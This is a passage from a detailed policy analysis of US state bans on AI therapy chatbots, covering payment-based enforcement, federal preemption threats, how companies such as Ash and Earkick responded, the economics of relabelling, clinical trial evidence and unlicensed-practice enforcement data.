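Online pharmacies are the closest tested comparison. Selling prescription drugs requires a licence, but a website can sell them from anywhere, and many sellers hide who they are. About 96% of the world's 35,000 online pharmacies operate illegally, according to a US Trade Representative report covered by Kurtenbach (2025). NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, counted thousands of new illegal ones every year (*Disrupting Illegal Online Pharmacies*, 2022). It also cites experts who have put the number active at any time at 30,000 to 40,000 for a decade. Penalties have clearly not eliminated illegal sellers, though nobody knows how many there would be without enforcement.

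Researchers then asked whether cutting off the sellers' money would work better. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 that sold counterfeit software. A programme handles payment and delivery for many websites and pays independent advertisers, often spammers, a commission on each sale. Over about two years, the researchers attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. Card issuers helped them trace each payment to the seller's bank. Only 30 banks handled all the successful orders.

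During the study, brand owners began complaining to the card networks about specific sellers' accounts. The networks could fine a bank that kept serving such a seller. All but a few of the accounts disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The table shows what happened to the researchers' next purchases from a programme after one of its accounts stopped being used. Percentages may not add to 100 because of rounding.

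| Next purchases | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded again | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints mostly drove the pharmacies to a different bank. Purchases stopped altogether after 13% of the complaints (only four accounts), slightly less often than when nobody had complained. The software sellers did much worse. One manufacturer complained about all the software programmes and then about each new account they opened, so a bank that took them on could expect trouble almost immediately. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programmes had closed, but McCoy and colleagues found two that kept their banks by removing the complaining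 manufacturer's products.

Even when a seller survived, losing the account cost it money. Banks that serve risky sellers commonly hold back 10% of each seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and the seller may forfeit this money when the account closes. For the largest programmes, the loss could exceed $1 million. If the example app's bank held back 10% for 180 days, it would be holding about $30,000 of the app's revenue from this state at any time, equal to three maximum fines in Illinois. The bank could keep that money without a hearing or the help of a foreign court.

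At the start of the study, close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct business code. After Visa tightened its rules in 2011, sellers began to disguise themselves as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months about 70% of payments were miscoded. Some pharmacies demanded a scan of the buyer's driving licence to keep out investigators, but this also drove away customers. An advertiser for one such pharmacy complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

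Later research found similar effects and limits. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) examined websites that sell attacks to knock other websites offline. The researchers reported 23 of them to PayPal, which began limiting their accounts. The average account then lasted 3.1 days, down from 7.8, and seven services closed. Most of the others switched to payment methods such as Bitcoin and seemed to lose customers as a result. The researchers had to keep monitoring the services to find new accounts. In a later study that traced payments for counterfeit goods, sellers again responded quickly to test purchases. "Anything you try - they adapt to", McCoy said in Global Security Mag's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*.

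### App stores, payment firms and model suppliers

An AI therapy app may depend on an app store to reach users, a payment firm to charge them and another company's AI model to write its replies. A state that can't reach the developer can often reach these companies, which are few, large and mostly American.

App stores already have suitable rules. Apple requires apps to comply with the law wherever the developer offers them, and Google makes developers declare health features. But neither the Illinois nor the Nevada therapy law gives app stores a separate duty to look for violations. If a state tried to fine a store for a developer's listing, the store would also probably invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Nevada Supreme Court rejected that defence from Meta because, in its view, the state was suing over the company's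 own statements and design.

Payment firms have stronger reasons to act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has brought 43 federal lawsuits since 2001 against companies and individuals that process card payments, according to Truth in Advertising's *FTC Actions against Payment Processors*. Visa's 2011 rules also prohibited transactions for the unlawful sale of prescription drugs and required banks that took on new online pharmacies to have at least $100 million in equity. Card networks could classify AI therapy as high-risk too, but it is illegal in only a few states, so closing an app's account everywhere would block lawful sales. Refusing payments from customers with Illinois billing addresses would be more proportionate, though no payment restriction would affect a free app.

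Companies that supply AI models set conditions on what their customers may build. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy, updated in September 2025, lists therapy and mental health among its high-risk uses. It requires a qualified professional to review advice before it reaches the person concerned, and the business to disclose that it uses AI. Taken literally, these terms would rule out, in every state and without a fine, many of the apps that Illinois bans.

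The suppliers' rules are contracts, however, and a supplier loses revenue when it cuts off a customer. NABP describes this problem among domain registrars, the companies that sell website addresses. Registrars that regularly act against illegal pharmacies put themselves at a disadvantage to registrars that don't. A supplier might also struggle to tell a therapy app from a wellness app without reading very private conversations. And a developer it cuts off can download an open-weight model, whose files are public, and run it on rented servers.

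The pharmacy research suggests that a state would need someone to follow up each time an app reappears. Software makers did this work because counterfeits cost them sales. For AI therapy, a licensing board or professional association could do it, perhaps by sending each app store and payment firm a monthly list of apps with transcripts attached. Removing apps one at a time would probably achieve little against an anonymous developer, but it could work much better against a foreign company with a known brand, which can't change its name as easily.

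### The federal threat to state laws

Some companies may hope that the state laws will not last. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, and asked the administration to draft a bill that would override many of them. The order exempted child safety laws from that proposal but did not mention therapy. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and legislatures went on to pass the five therapy laws of 2026. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

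The main conflict has been over Colorado's broader AI law, not its therapy law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed. In late October, Addicting Info's explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?* still treated Colorado as the test case in the courts. A ruling there would affect therapy laws only if the court's reasoning extended well beyond discrimination.

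The FTC has also proposed a policy statement warning that companies could be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. This is a weak threat to the therapy laws, because a company that stops its chatbot from claiming to be a licensed psychiatrist is making the output more accurate.

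In November 2026 the Justice Department announced another task force, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its stated purpose is to police misuse, so it does not obviously threaten state therapy laws.

Congress could do much more than the president, and two drafts would have different effects:

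- A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names its sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Most of the therapy laws target what companies offer or claim, so they would probably survive. Tennessee's, which covers anyone who "develops or deploys" a system, might partly conflict with it.
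- A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its final wording, this could remove the therapy laws altogether.

Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a federal framework, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a law that overrides the states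 would probably need support from both parties.

Doubt about whether a law will survive weakens its deterrent effect while it is still in force. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that Congress or a court will block the fine before the company has to pay. For the example app, the sanction probability would fall from 12% to 8.4%, and the state would have to count 500 violations instead of 350. For the foreign developer, the number would rise from 2,800 to 4,000, but the increase would not matter because 2,800 was already too many.

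The doubt should have less effect on cheap changes. Deleting the word "therapist" from an advertisement costs little, so a company has little reason to delay it. Withdrawing a profitable app costs $420,000 a year in the example, so a founder who expects Congress to act soon has a good reason to wait. That founder would gain from a three-year pause on enforcement if the state could not later punish conduct from before or during the pause.

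A federal bill aimed at state AI laws might remove the new bans and their fines. States can reduce this risk by relying on laws that are not about AI, as Pennsylvania did against Character.AI. Such a bill might still leave states free to sue a chatbot company for practising medicine without a licence.

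## How companies have responded

Some AI providers reacted before any court or federal law had settled whether the bans would last. Ash, a therapy chatbot, blocked new users in Illinois within about a week of the governor signing the ban, before the state had fined anyone. Earkick, a competitor, stayed in Illinois but stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor, and other companies changed nothing.

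### Ash

The New York company Slingshot AI launched Ash in July 2025 as "the first AI designed for therapy", with $93 million from investors, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026), a health news site. In August, people in Illinois who tried to set up a profile saw a message saying that the state was still working out its policy and that the company had "decided not to operate in Illinois", according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*. By October, the company was using the message to ask users to email their legislators and to complain that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm", according to Shastri's *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (2025).

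These reports mention a block only in Illinois, where the maximum fine is $10,000. Nevada's maximum is $15,000, and its law took effect a month earlier. If Ash stayed open in Nevada, the size of the fine can't explain why it blocked users in Illinois. The breadth of the Illinois ban is a likelier reason, along with the risk that investors and business partners would object to an openly unlawful service. Illinois also has less than 4% of the US population, so a national app could leave the state and lose relatively few of its users.

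In January 2026, Slingshot AI told users in the United Kingdom that Ash would no longer be available there, citing concerns that it broke the rules. *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT* (Aguilar, 2026) explains that British regulators give companies little room to claim that a product is for wellness and therefore not a medical device. American rules are more open to argument, and Slingshot has taken advantage of this. In slides on the FDA's website, it calls Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles. One slide shows a user asking whether Ash can act like a therapist, and Ash replying that it is not one.

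Apple's store still listed Ash at the end of October 2026. The listing by then described it as an AI for "mental health and emotional support", though it also offered each user the right "therapeutic style". ClearHealthCosts was still quoting the old therapy slogan in August, so the change was either recent or incomplete. The listing did not mention Illinois, so it is unclear whether the block was still in place.

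### Earkick

Earkick's founders at first avoided calling their chatbot a therapist. When users began using the word in reviews, the company adopted it so that the app would show up in searches, Shastri reported. An earlier App Store page, Earkick's *AI Therapist*, put the word in the app's name. In late September 2025, the company replaced "Your empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care" on its website. The chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called parts of the Illinois law "very muddy" and kept the app available in the state.

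In the company's paper *New Laws, Same Mission*, Stephan and Bay (2025) had already written that such a change, whether new wording or state-by-state adjustments, could "ship quickly without disrupting anyone's daily routine". The paper also says the Illinois bill would block chatbots from giving therapeutic advice directly to users, so the company knew that the bill covered more than names. In January 2026, the paper's web page still carried a disclaimer about the "Earkick AI Therapist".

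By June 2026, Apple's page for Earkick called the app a "Self Care AI Coach". The page also claimed that regular use could reduce anxiety by up to 50%, and advertised exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment for anxiety and depression. Because Illinois counts services that "improve" mental health as therapy, the ban may still cover the app despite its new name.

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a risk assessment by a non-profit that rates technology for children, reports that Earkick disappeared from the App Store in April 2026, while its researchers were testing the app. Youper, a similar app with over 3 million reported users, disappeared from both Apple's and Google's stores on April 27. Neither company gave a reason. The state bans may have contributed, but so may money trouble or a dispute with the stores. Both apps were still unavailable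 on May 18, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026). ClearHealthCosts described both as current products in August, so they may have returned.

### Closing, waiting and adding a clinician

Yara AI, a start-up with less than $1 million in funds and a few thousand users, closed in November 2025. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood said the main reason was safety, because AI became dangerous once someone in crisis used it. He also told Lazzaro (2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*) that the Illinois law had made it harder to raise money, since the company would have to show investors it would not "sleepwalk into liability". Yara had built one mode for emotional support and another for moving people in crisis toward human help, using a definition partly inspired by the Illinois act.

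The ban therefore affected Yara through its investors and engineers, without a fine. But the company had run out of money in July, the month before the governor signed the act, so the law can hardly have been the main cause of its closure. Woebot, an older therapy chatbot, had also closed by then, mostly because of the cost of federal authorisation.

Some app makers told Shastri they would make no changes until the law was clearer. Therapist characters also remained on Character.AI. In January 2026, five months after the Illinois ban began, Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) described tests of five of these characters, several of which encouraged negative attitudes toward medical professionals. Talkspace, which sells therapy with human clinicians, launched a chatbot in 2026 and said a clinician could step in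 if a conversation became too negative. This is closer to what Illinois requires, but having a clinician on call may not be enough, because under the act a licensed professional must conduct the therapy.

These cases show that a ban can change what companies do before a regulator acts. They can't show how much the fine added, because the same companies also had to consider bad publicity, nervous investors and the fact that they would be breaking the law. The cases are also a poor sample, because reporters mostly hear about the few companies that announce something. Common Sense Media counts thousands of apps in the stores' mental health and wellness categories, and a company that quietly ignored the law would not appear in these articles.

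No published study appears to have compared the availability or use of therapy apps before and after a ban. Such a study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could record which apps accept new users in Illinois and neighbouring Indiana and Wisconsin, and compare monthly downloads in the three states from early 2025 onward. Slingshot's sign-up data would show how many people the Illinois block turned away, but not where they went next.

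### Why a higher fine can produce more relabelling

Relabelling means changing a product's description while leaving its function largely the same. The laws encourage it because they depend so much on how products are described. Illinois, for example, exempts apps "sold as nothing more than self-help", as Lopopolo put it in *U.S. states are all over the map* (2026).

Changing an app's description may be enough to comply in Colorado and Tennessee, but in Illinois an app that still treats depression under a new name may remain illegal and be harder to catch. Economists use the term "avoidance" for effort that lowers the chance of a penalty without ending the offence. Arun Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) added it to Becker's model of crime. Malik showed that Becker's case for very high fines no longer follows when offenders can spend money to escape detection, because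 higher fines give them more reason to do so.

The example app gains $420,000 a year by offering therapy in one state. Suppose the state counts 100 violations and has a 12% chance of collecting fines for them. If the company relabels the app, it loses a fifth of that gain because fewer people find the app, but the chance of a sanction drops to 2% because the advertising no longer reveals that the app offers therapy. If the company withdraws, it gains nothing. The table shows what it expects to keep after fines.

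| Fine per violation | Carry on openly | Relabel | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $360,000 | $326,000 | Carry on openly |
| $10,000 | $300,000 | $316,000 | Relabel |
| $50,000 | −$180,000 | $236,000 | Relabel |
| $200,000 | −$1,980,000 | −$64,000 | Withdraw |

The company switches to relabelling once the fine passes $8,400 and does not withdraw until the fine passes $168,000, so raising it between those amounts does not take the service off the market. If relabelling were impossible, the company would withdraw at $35,000. A fine of $168,000 for each of 100 violations comes to $16.8 million, which a small company could not pay, so in practice it might never withdraw.

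Improving detection works better against relabelling. If investigators tested what apps say in conversation, and a relabelled app faced the same 12% chance of detection as an open one, the new label would save the company nothing and it would again withdraw at $35,000. Utah's "reasonable person" test also makes a label worth less. Punishing relabelling is less promising. Chris Sanchirico argued in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that penalties for hiding an offence also encourage offenders to conceal that they hid it. A company fined for a misleading label might pay its lawyers to write a better one.

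Frederic Reamer, a social work professor who serves as an expert witness in malpractice and licensing cases, doubts that the labels offer much protection. He told ClearHealthCosts that he guessed companies had lawyers choosing phrases such as "on-demand emotional support", but that in his experience a state like Illinois would look at what the app does: "Call it whatever you want." He may be right about cases that reach a hearing, but the label has most of its effect earlier, when an agency that relies on complaints decides which apps to look into.

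Relabelling has some value for users, too. Common Sense Media warns that people may trust a product more if it appears clinical, and that a teenager who believes a tool is clinically designed may be less likely to seek other help when it fails. An app that stops calling itself a therapist could reduce that risk even if its replies stay the same.

### General-purpose chatbots

The apps in these cases have far fewer users than ChatGPT. According to Lazzaro, OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, at least four times the 250,000 total users Earkick claims. A March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF suggests that three in ten young adults use AI chatbots or apps for mental health support, according to Common Sense Media, whose own 2024 survey suggests the same proportion for teenagers.

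Such figures need some care because, as Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curbside Chatbots*, most surveys count everything from a crisis conversation to looking up a clinic as mental health use. Their own research shows that general-purpose models give treatment advice when asked. They sent 41 models 19 descriptions of patients, most with a mental health condition, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. The models mostly recommended treatments that they rated well when shown a full list of options. When asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, the models more often named options they had rated below zero, usually with conditions attached.

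The bans mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company behind Ash complained that the Illinois law therefore pushes people from a specialised tool to an unspecialised one. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Braidwood said many of Yara's potential users were already relying on such chatbots. If so, a ban on therapy apps would push fewer people towards them than it seems.

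Suppose that therapy apps do more harm than good, and that after a ban half of their users switch to ChatGPT and the rest use nothing. The ban reduces harm unless ChatGPT is more than twice as harmful per user as the apps. If nine in ten switch, the ban increases harm if ChatGPT is more than about 11% more harmful. If the apps do more good than harm, the people who stop using AI are also worse off.

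Specialised apps are not clearly safer than general-purpose chatbots. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford had over 3,100 exchanges with five of these apps and found the same failures they had found in the chatbots, including missed warning signs. They rated Wysa, an app with more than 6 million reported users, an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers. Two apps that schools provide did better because people supervised them. In simulated crises, a person telephoned the test user's guardian within 15 minutes. But one of the two apps marked a disclosure of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None".

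### Do therapy chatbots help?

The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025) recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, put the other 104 on a waiting list, and measured symptoms at four and eight weeks.

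| Average fall in symptom score | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 |
| Depression, 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 |
| Anxiety, 4 weeks | 2.32 | 0.13 |
| Anxiety, 8 weeks | 3.18 | 1.11 |

Dartmouth advertised that Therabot users' depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, but that figure includes improvement that might have happened without Therabot. People on the waiting list also improved, by more than half as much at eight weeks. The remaining difference is large for a mental health treatment, but part of it could come from the attention and hope that any new treatment brings, since people on a waiting list know they aren't getting one.

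Shastri noted that a human also monitored every Therabot conversation and intervened if a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and its results don't show how an unsupervised app would perform. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory leads the research, wants larger trials and thinks the industry should be much more cautious. In August, VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) still described Therabot as the first generative AI chatbot for mental health with clinical results from a published trial.

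Other results are weaker. Slingshot studied about 300 Ash users with researchers from New York University and reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The study had no control group, so the users might have improved without it. Common Sense Media's review of the wider research found small to moderate short-term effects on depression in adults, which mostly faded. In the largest study of young people, students who used a school app felt less distressed at first but not after three months. In one direct comparison, users of ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot from the 1960s, improved more than users of a purpose-built AI. If other studies find the same, some of the benefit may come from answering questions about oneself.

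Evidence of harm is also incomplete, partly because it comes from tests with simulated users. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose chatbots in September 2026. In each, the simulated user began by disclosing suicidal thoughts. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply 99.7% of the time. The user then refused, up to ten times.

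After that, the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help. On average, Claude Opus 5.5, the least persistent, stopped almost immediately, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94 of the ten refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations, and those that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less.

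Gemini 3.7 Flash's replies almost never included a question about the user's safety once the subject changed, while the Claude models' replies nearly always included one after a refusal. Persistence is an imperfect measure of safety, however. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, and consumer apps may add safeguards that their tests bypassed. Still, the results suggest that a rule requiring chatbots to mention a crisis line would change very little, because these chatbots already mention one.

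Having a human therapist does not remove the risk. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend. One case can't show whether the chatbot made things worse or whether she would otherwise have told someone.

### What the bans may cost

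Critics argue that the bans shut out useful products along with dangerous ones. *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, found that no scientists or companies working on automated mental health care took part in Nevada's hearings. A representative of the state's school boards suggested exempting products that a federal regulator had approved, but the bill's sponsor considered the idea unfriendly and the committee did not adopt it. Reason accepts that the industry failed to make its case.

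In *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, Rinehart (2025) objects to the Illinois law's stated aim of protecting therapists' jobs, asks whether the ban covers journaling apps that track mood, and prefers Utah's approach. Jacobson complains that Illinois gives a careful developer no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective, while the existing system of care is "really failing folks".

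Supporters reply that the state already stops unlicensed humans. Kyle Hillman of the National Association of Social Workers, who lobbied for both the Illinois and Nevada bills, told Axios that the department would quickly shut down anyone who opened a shop and posed as a clinical social worker. Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Illinois act, said care could not be left to "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability", according to the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy*. Hillman also responded to the argument that therapists are scarce, saying that offering a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts for that reason was "such a privileged position".

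Social workers benefit from keeping competitors out and app makers from being let in, so self-interest doesn't show which side is right. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association takes a middle position. She told Shastri that chatbots grounded in science and monitored by humans could help people before they reach a crisis, but that no such products were on the market yet.

If she is right, the bans have done patients little harm so far. Therabot was still in testing in October 2025, and no controlled trial shows that Illinois residents lost an effective treatment when Ash became unavailable there. Some of them probably lost something they valued, especially if they could not afford a therapist or get an appointment. The harm would be much greater if large trials showed that a chatbot worked and Illinois still had no way to allow it.

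Relabelling would also be least likely to help the maker of such a product. A company with little evidence can call its app a self-care coach and keep offering it, but one that has spent years showing that its chatbot treats depression needs to say so to doctors, insurers and federal regulators. Once it does, it can no longer use the self-help exception.

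## What enforcement against unlicensed practice shows

The AI therapy bans have almost no enforcement record yet, but legislators modelled them on laws that states have used for decades against people who practise medicine or therapy without a licence. States have brought thousands of cases under those laws, but the cases provide little information about fines.

### Penalties for people without a licence

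A state can usually order an unlicensed practitioner to stop, fine her, ask a court for an injunction or charge her with a crime. Florida can do all four under *Unlicensed practice of a health care profession*, a section of the Florida Statutes. Its health department can send a cease-and-desist notice as soon as it has probable cause, and the recipient has no right to a hearing about the notice. If she ignores it, the department can go to court. The department can also fine her between $500 and $5,000 per incident, and each day she continues after the notice is a separate violation. Practising or offering to practise without a licence is a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in jail.

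Florida already has something close to a warning followed by a daily fine. The example app earns about $1,150 a day from breaking the law. If Florida applied its maximum fine of $5,000 a day to the app, the company should stop after the notice if it thought its chance of paying was above 23%.

The $10,000 maximum in Illinois's AI act matches the state's older licensing acts. *Unlicensed practice; violation; civil penalty*, a section of the Illinois General Assembly's counselling act, applies that maximum to anyone who practises, or offers to practise, as a professional counsellor without a licence. The General Assembly's acts on social work and on marriage and family therapists each have a section with the same title and maximum. Under all three acts, the licensing department sets the amount after a hearing. FindLaw's *Unlicensed practice; violation; civil penalty*, from another Illinois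 licensing act, gives the violator 60 days to pay and treats the order as a court judgment, as the AI act does.

The legislature seems to have carried the $10,000 figure over from these acts without working out what would deter a software company. That is a serious sum for a person posing as a counsellor. It comes to $400 per client if she has 25 clients, but only $2 per user for the example app, which has 5,000 users.

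### Complaints and orders in Florida and Washington

Florida publishes unusually detailed figures. The Florida Department of Health's *Annual Report and Long-Range Plan* (2025) reports that in the year to June 2025, the state received 1,566 complaints about unlicensed health care, completed 1,499 investigations, issued 609 cease-and-desist orders and referred 641 cases to law enforcement. The table shows how the results differed between professions. The therapy row adds up the department's figures for psychologists, clinical social workers, mental health counsellors, and marriage and family therapists, including interns and provisional licences.

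| Profession that the person lacked a licence for | Complaints | Orders to stop | Orders per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies | 119 | 84 | 71 |
| Massage therapists and establishments | 535 | 297 | 56 |
| Medical doctors | 190 | 37 | 19 |
| Therapy professions | 123 | 17 | 14 |
| All professions | 1,566 | 609 | 39 |

These are rough success rates, because some orders came from complaints made the previous year. But the overall rate looks stable. The Florida Department of Health's *Quarterly Performance Report* lists 982 complaints and 407 orders from July 2025 to March 2026, or 41 orders per 100 complaints.

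The low rate for therapy is a bad sign for the AI bans. It is probably low partly because investigators can see the premises and equipment of a massage parlour or pharmacy, while therapy consists of private conversation. Florida also inspected massage establishments 9,599 times during the year, and inspectors probably found some people working without licences. Complaints about therapists may also be weaker, since life coaches and religious counsellors can lawfully do much of what a therapist does. Complaints about AI therapy would have the same problem, because so many companies market their apps as self-help.

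Suppose Illinois did as well with AI complaints as Florida does with complaints about unlicensed therapists, and fined everyone it ordered to stop. If it also noticed half of all violations and collected 80% of its fines, as in the running example, the probability of a sanction would be about 5.5% instead of the example's 12%. The state would then have to count about 760 violations, instead of 350, to deter the app.

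Even that is probably optimistic, because an order to stop can be issued without a fine. Florida reports that 444 complaints against licensed practitioners ended in a fine during the year, but its table on unlicensed activity has no column for fines. The department does not publish the total fined for unlicensed activity, but if each of the 609 orders had led to one fine, it would have been between $304,500 and about $3 million.

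Fines are probably a small part of the income of Florida's fund for unlicensed activity, though its accounts are only limited evidence of this. The fund took in $704,048 and spent $215,019 between July and September 2025, according to the Florida Department of Health's *Quarterly Performance Report 1* (2026). That income combines fines with a $5 fee that practitioners pay when they get or renew a licence. Florida issued or renewed about 772,000 licences in the previous year, so the fee alone could bring in about $965,000 in an average quarter. In massage therapy, which accounts for almost half of Florida's orders to stop unlicensed practice, the unlicensed-activity account was $8.3 million in deficit by June 2025.

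Washington State brings fewer cases. The *2021-23 Uniform Disciplinary Act (UDA) Report* (Thomas, 2023) records 318 completed investigations of unlicensed practice and 62 cease-and-desist orders over two years, or about one order for every five investigations, compared with about two for every five in Florida. Washington's orders may include a fine, but the report does not count those separately.

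Individual cases suggest that Washington's fines can be small. In October 2025, a woman who had never held a physician's licence agreed to stop giving mesotherapy, which involves injections into the skin, and to pay $1,000, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *State disciplines health care providers* (2025). That month, the state also notified another woman that it intended to order her to stop practising as a counsellor without a licence. The department said she had seen patients between October 2023 and June 2024, so the notice came 16 months after the last session it cited.

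Neither state's annual figures include repeat offending, so it is unclear whether people who receive a cease-and-desist order stop practicing illegally for good or move to another town and start again under another name. Florida could find out fairly cheaply by checking, say, 200 of the people it ordered to stop two years ago.

### Why counting cases cannot measure deterrence

Florida issued 505 cease-and-desist orders in the year to June 2024, according to the Florida Department of Health's *MQA Annual Report and Long-Range Plan* (2024), and 609 the following year. This 21% increase could mean that more people were practising illegally, which would suggest that deterrence was failing, or that the state was catching more of them, which might strengthen deterrence.

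The number of cases is the number of violations multiplied by the share the state catches. If 10,000 people practise illegally and the state catches 5%, it has 500 cases. If deterrence then halves the number of offenders while better detection doubles the share caught, the state still has 500 cases.

Florida's figures for licensed practitioners show how much a change in detection can increase complaints without a matching rise in misconduct. Total complaints rose from 10,923 in one quarter to 29,393 in the next because a new law required more practitioners to keep their fingerprints on file, and the department began logging each match with a criminal database as a complaint. Fingerprint matches made up 22,374 of the 29,393 complaints. A similar change may explain why complaints about unlicensed pharmacies rose by 284% in the year to June 2025.

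No published study appears to have estimated how much fines reduce unlicensed health care. A good study would need a measure of illegal practice that does not depend on enforcement. Researchers could, for example, count advertisements for unlicensed services monthly in several states, and compare the trend in a state that raised its fines with that in states that did not. This would be easier for AI therapy than for massage, because researchers could count app store listings.

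### The teeth-whitening letters

North Carolina's dental board once drove a whole group of competitors out of the teeth-whitening market without fining any of them. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists, and many dentists earned substantial fees from whitening. When salons and shopping mall kiosks began to offer the service for less in the early 2000s, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers.

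Starting in 2006, North Carolina's dental board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters to people who offered teeth whitening and to companies that made whitening products. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The board also urged mall operators to remove whitening kiosks, and it persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn beauticians against offering the service. Non-dentists stopped offering whitening in the state.

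North Carolina law did not say whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry, and the state's dental board had no power to order non-dentists to stop without going to court. The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of unfairly restricting competition. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a licensing board controlled by people who work in the profession is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

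The letters worked although the law behind them was doubtful, which suggests that small businesses do not calculate an expected penalty very carefully. A kiosk owner who gets an official letter about a crime may decide that whitening teeth isn't worth the worry, especially if her landlord has received a letter too. A letter from Illinois might similarly deter a two-person start-up, and the state could also write to Apple or Google, which host apps much as a mall operator hosts kiosks. A company with $93 million from investors, however, would ask its lawyers whether the state was likely to win.

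But the case is also a reason to be wary of licensing bodies. The board removed a cheaper service with little evidence that it was dangerous. When Illinois's licensing department announced the AI act, it said the law would protect the jobs of behavioural health workers as well as patients, so it is reasonable to suspect that the act, too, is partly meant to limit competition. The legal risk is smaller in Illinois because a state department enforces the act, rather than a board of practising therapists. In Nevada, Maine and Vermont, licensing boards enforce parts of the AI laws, but mainly against their own licensees. A board that started writing to chatbot companies would have to be more careful.

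### DoNotPay and Pieces Technologies

Before the therapy bans existed, regulators also acted against companies that claimed their AI could do professional work. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its work. The commissioners unanimously approved a final order in January 2025 that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

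The payment equalled about 19 maximum fines in Illinois, but was less than half of what the example app gains from one year of breaking the law. The restrictions on future conduct may matter more. DoNotPay cannot advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer without evidence, and the FTC says this restriction covers claims to substitute for any professional service. If the company breaks the order, the commission can seek more than $50,000 for each violation, so a second offence could cost it far more than the first.

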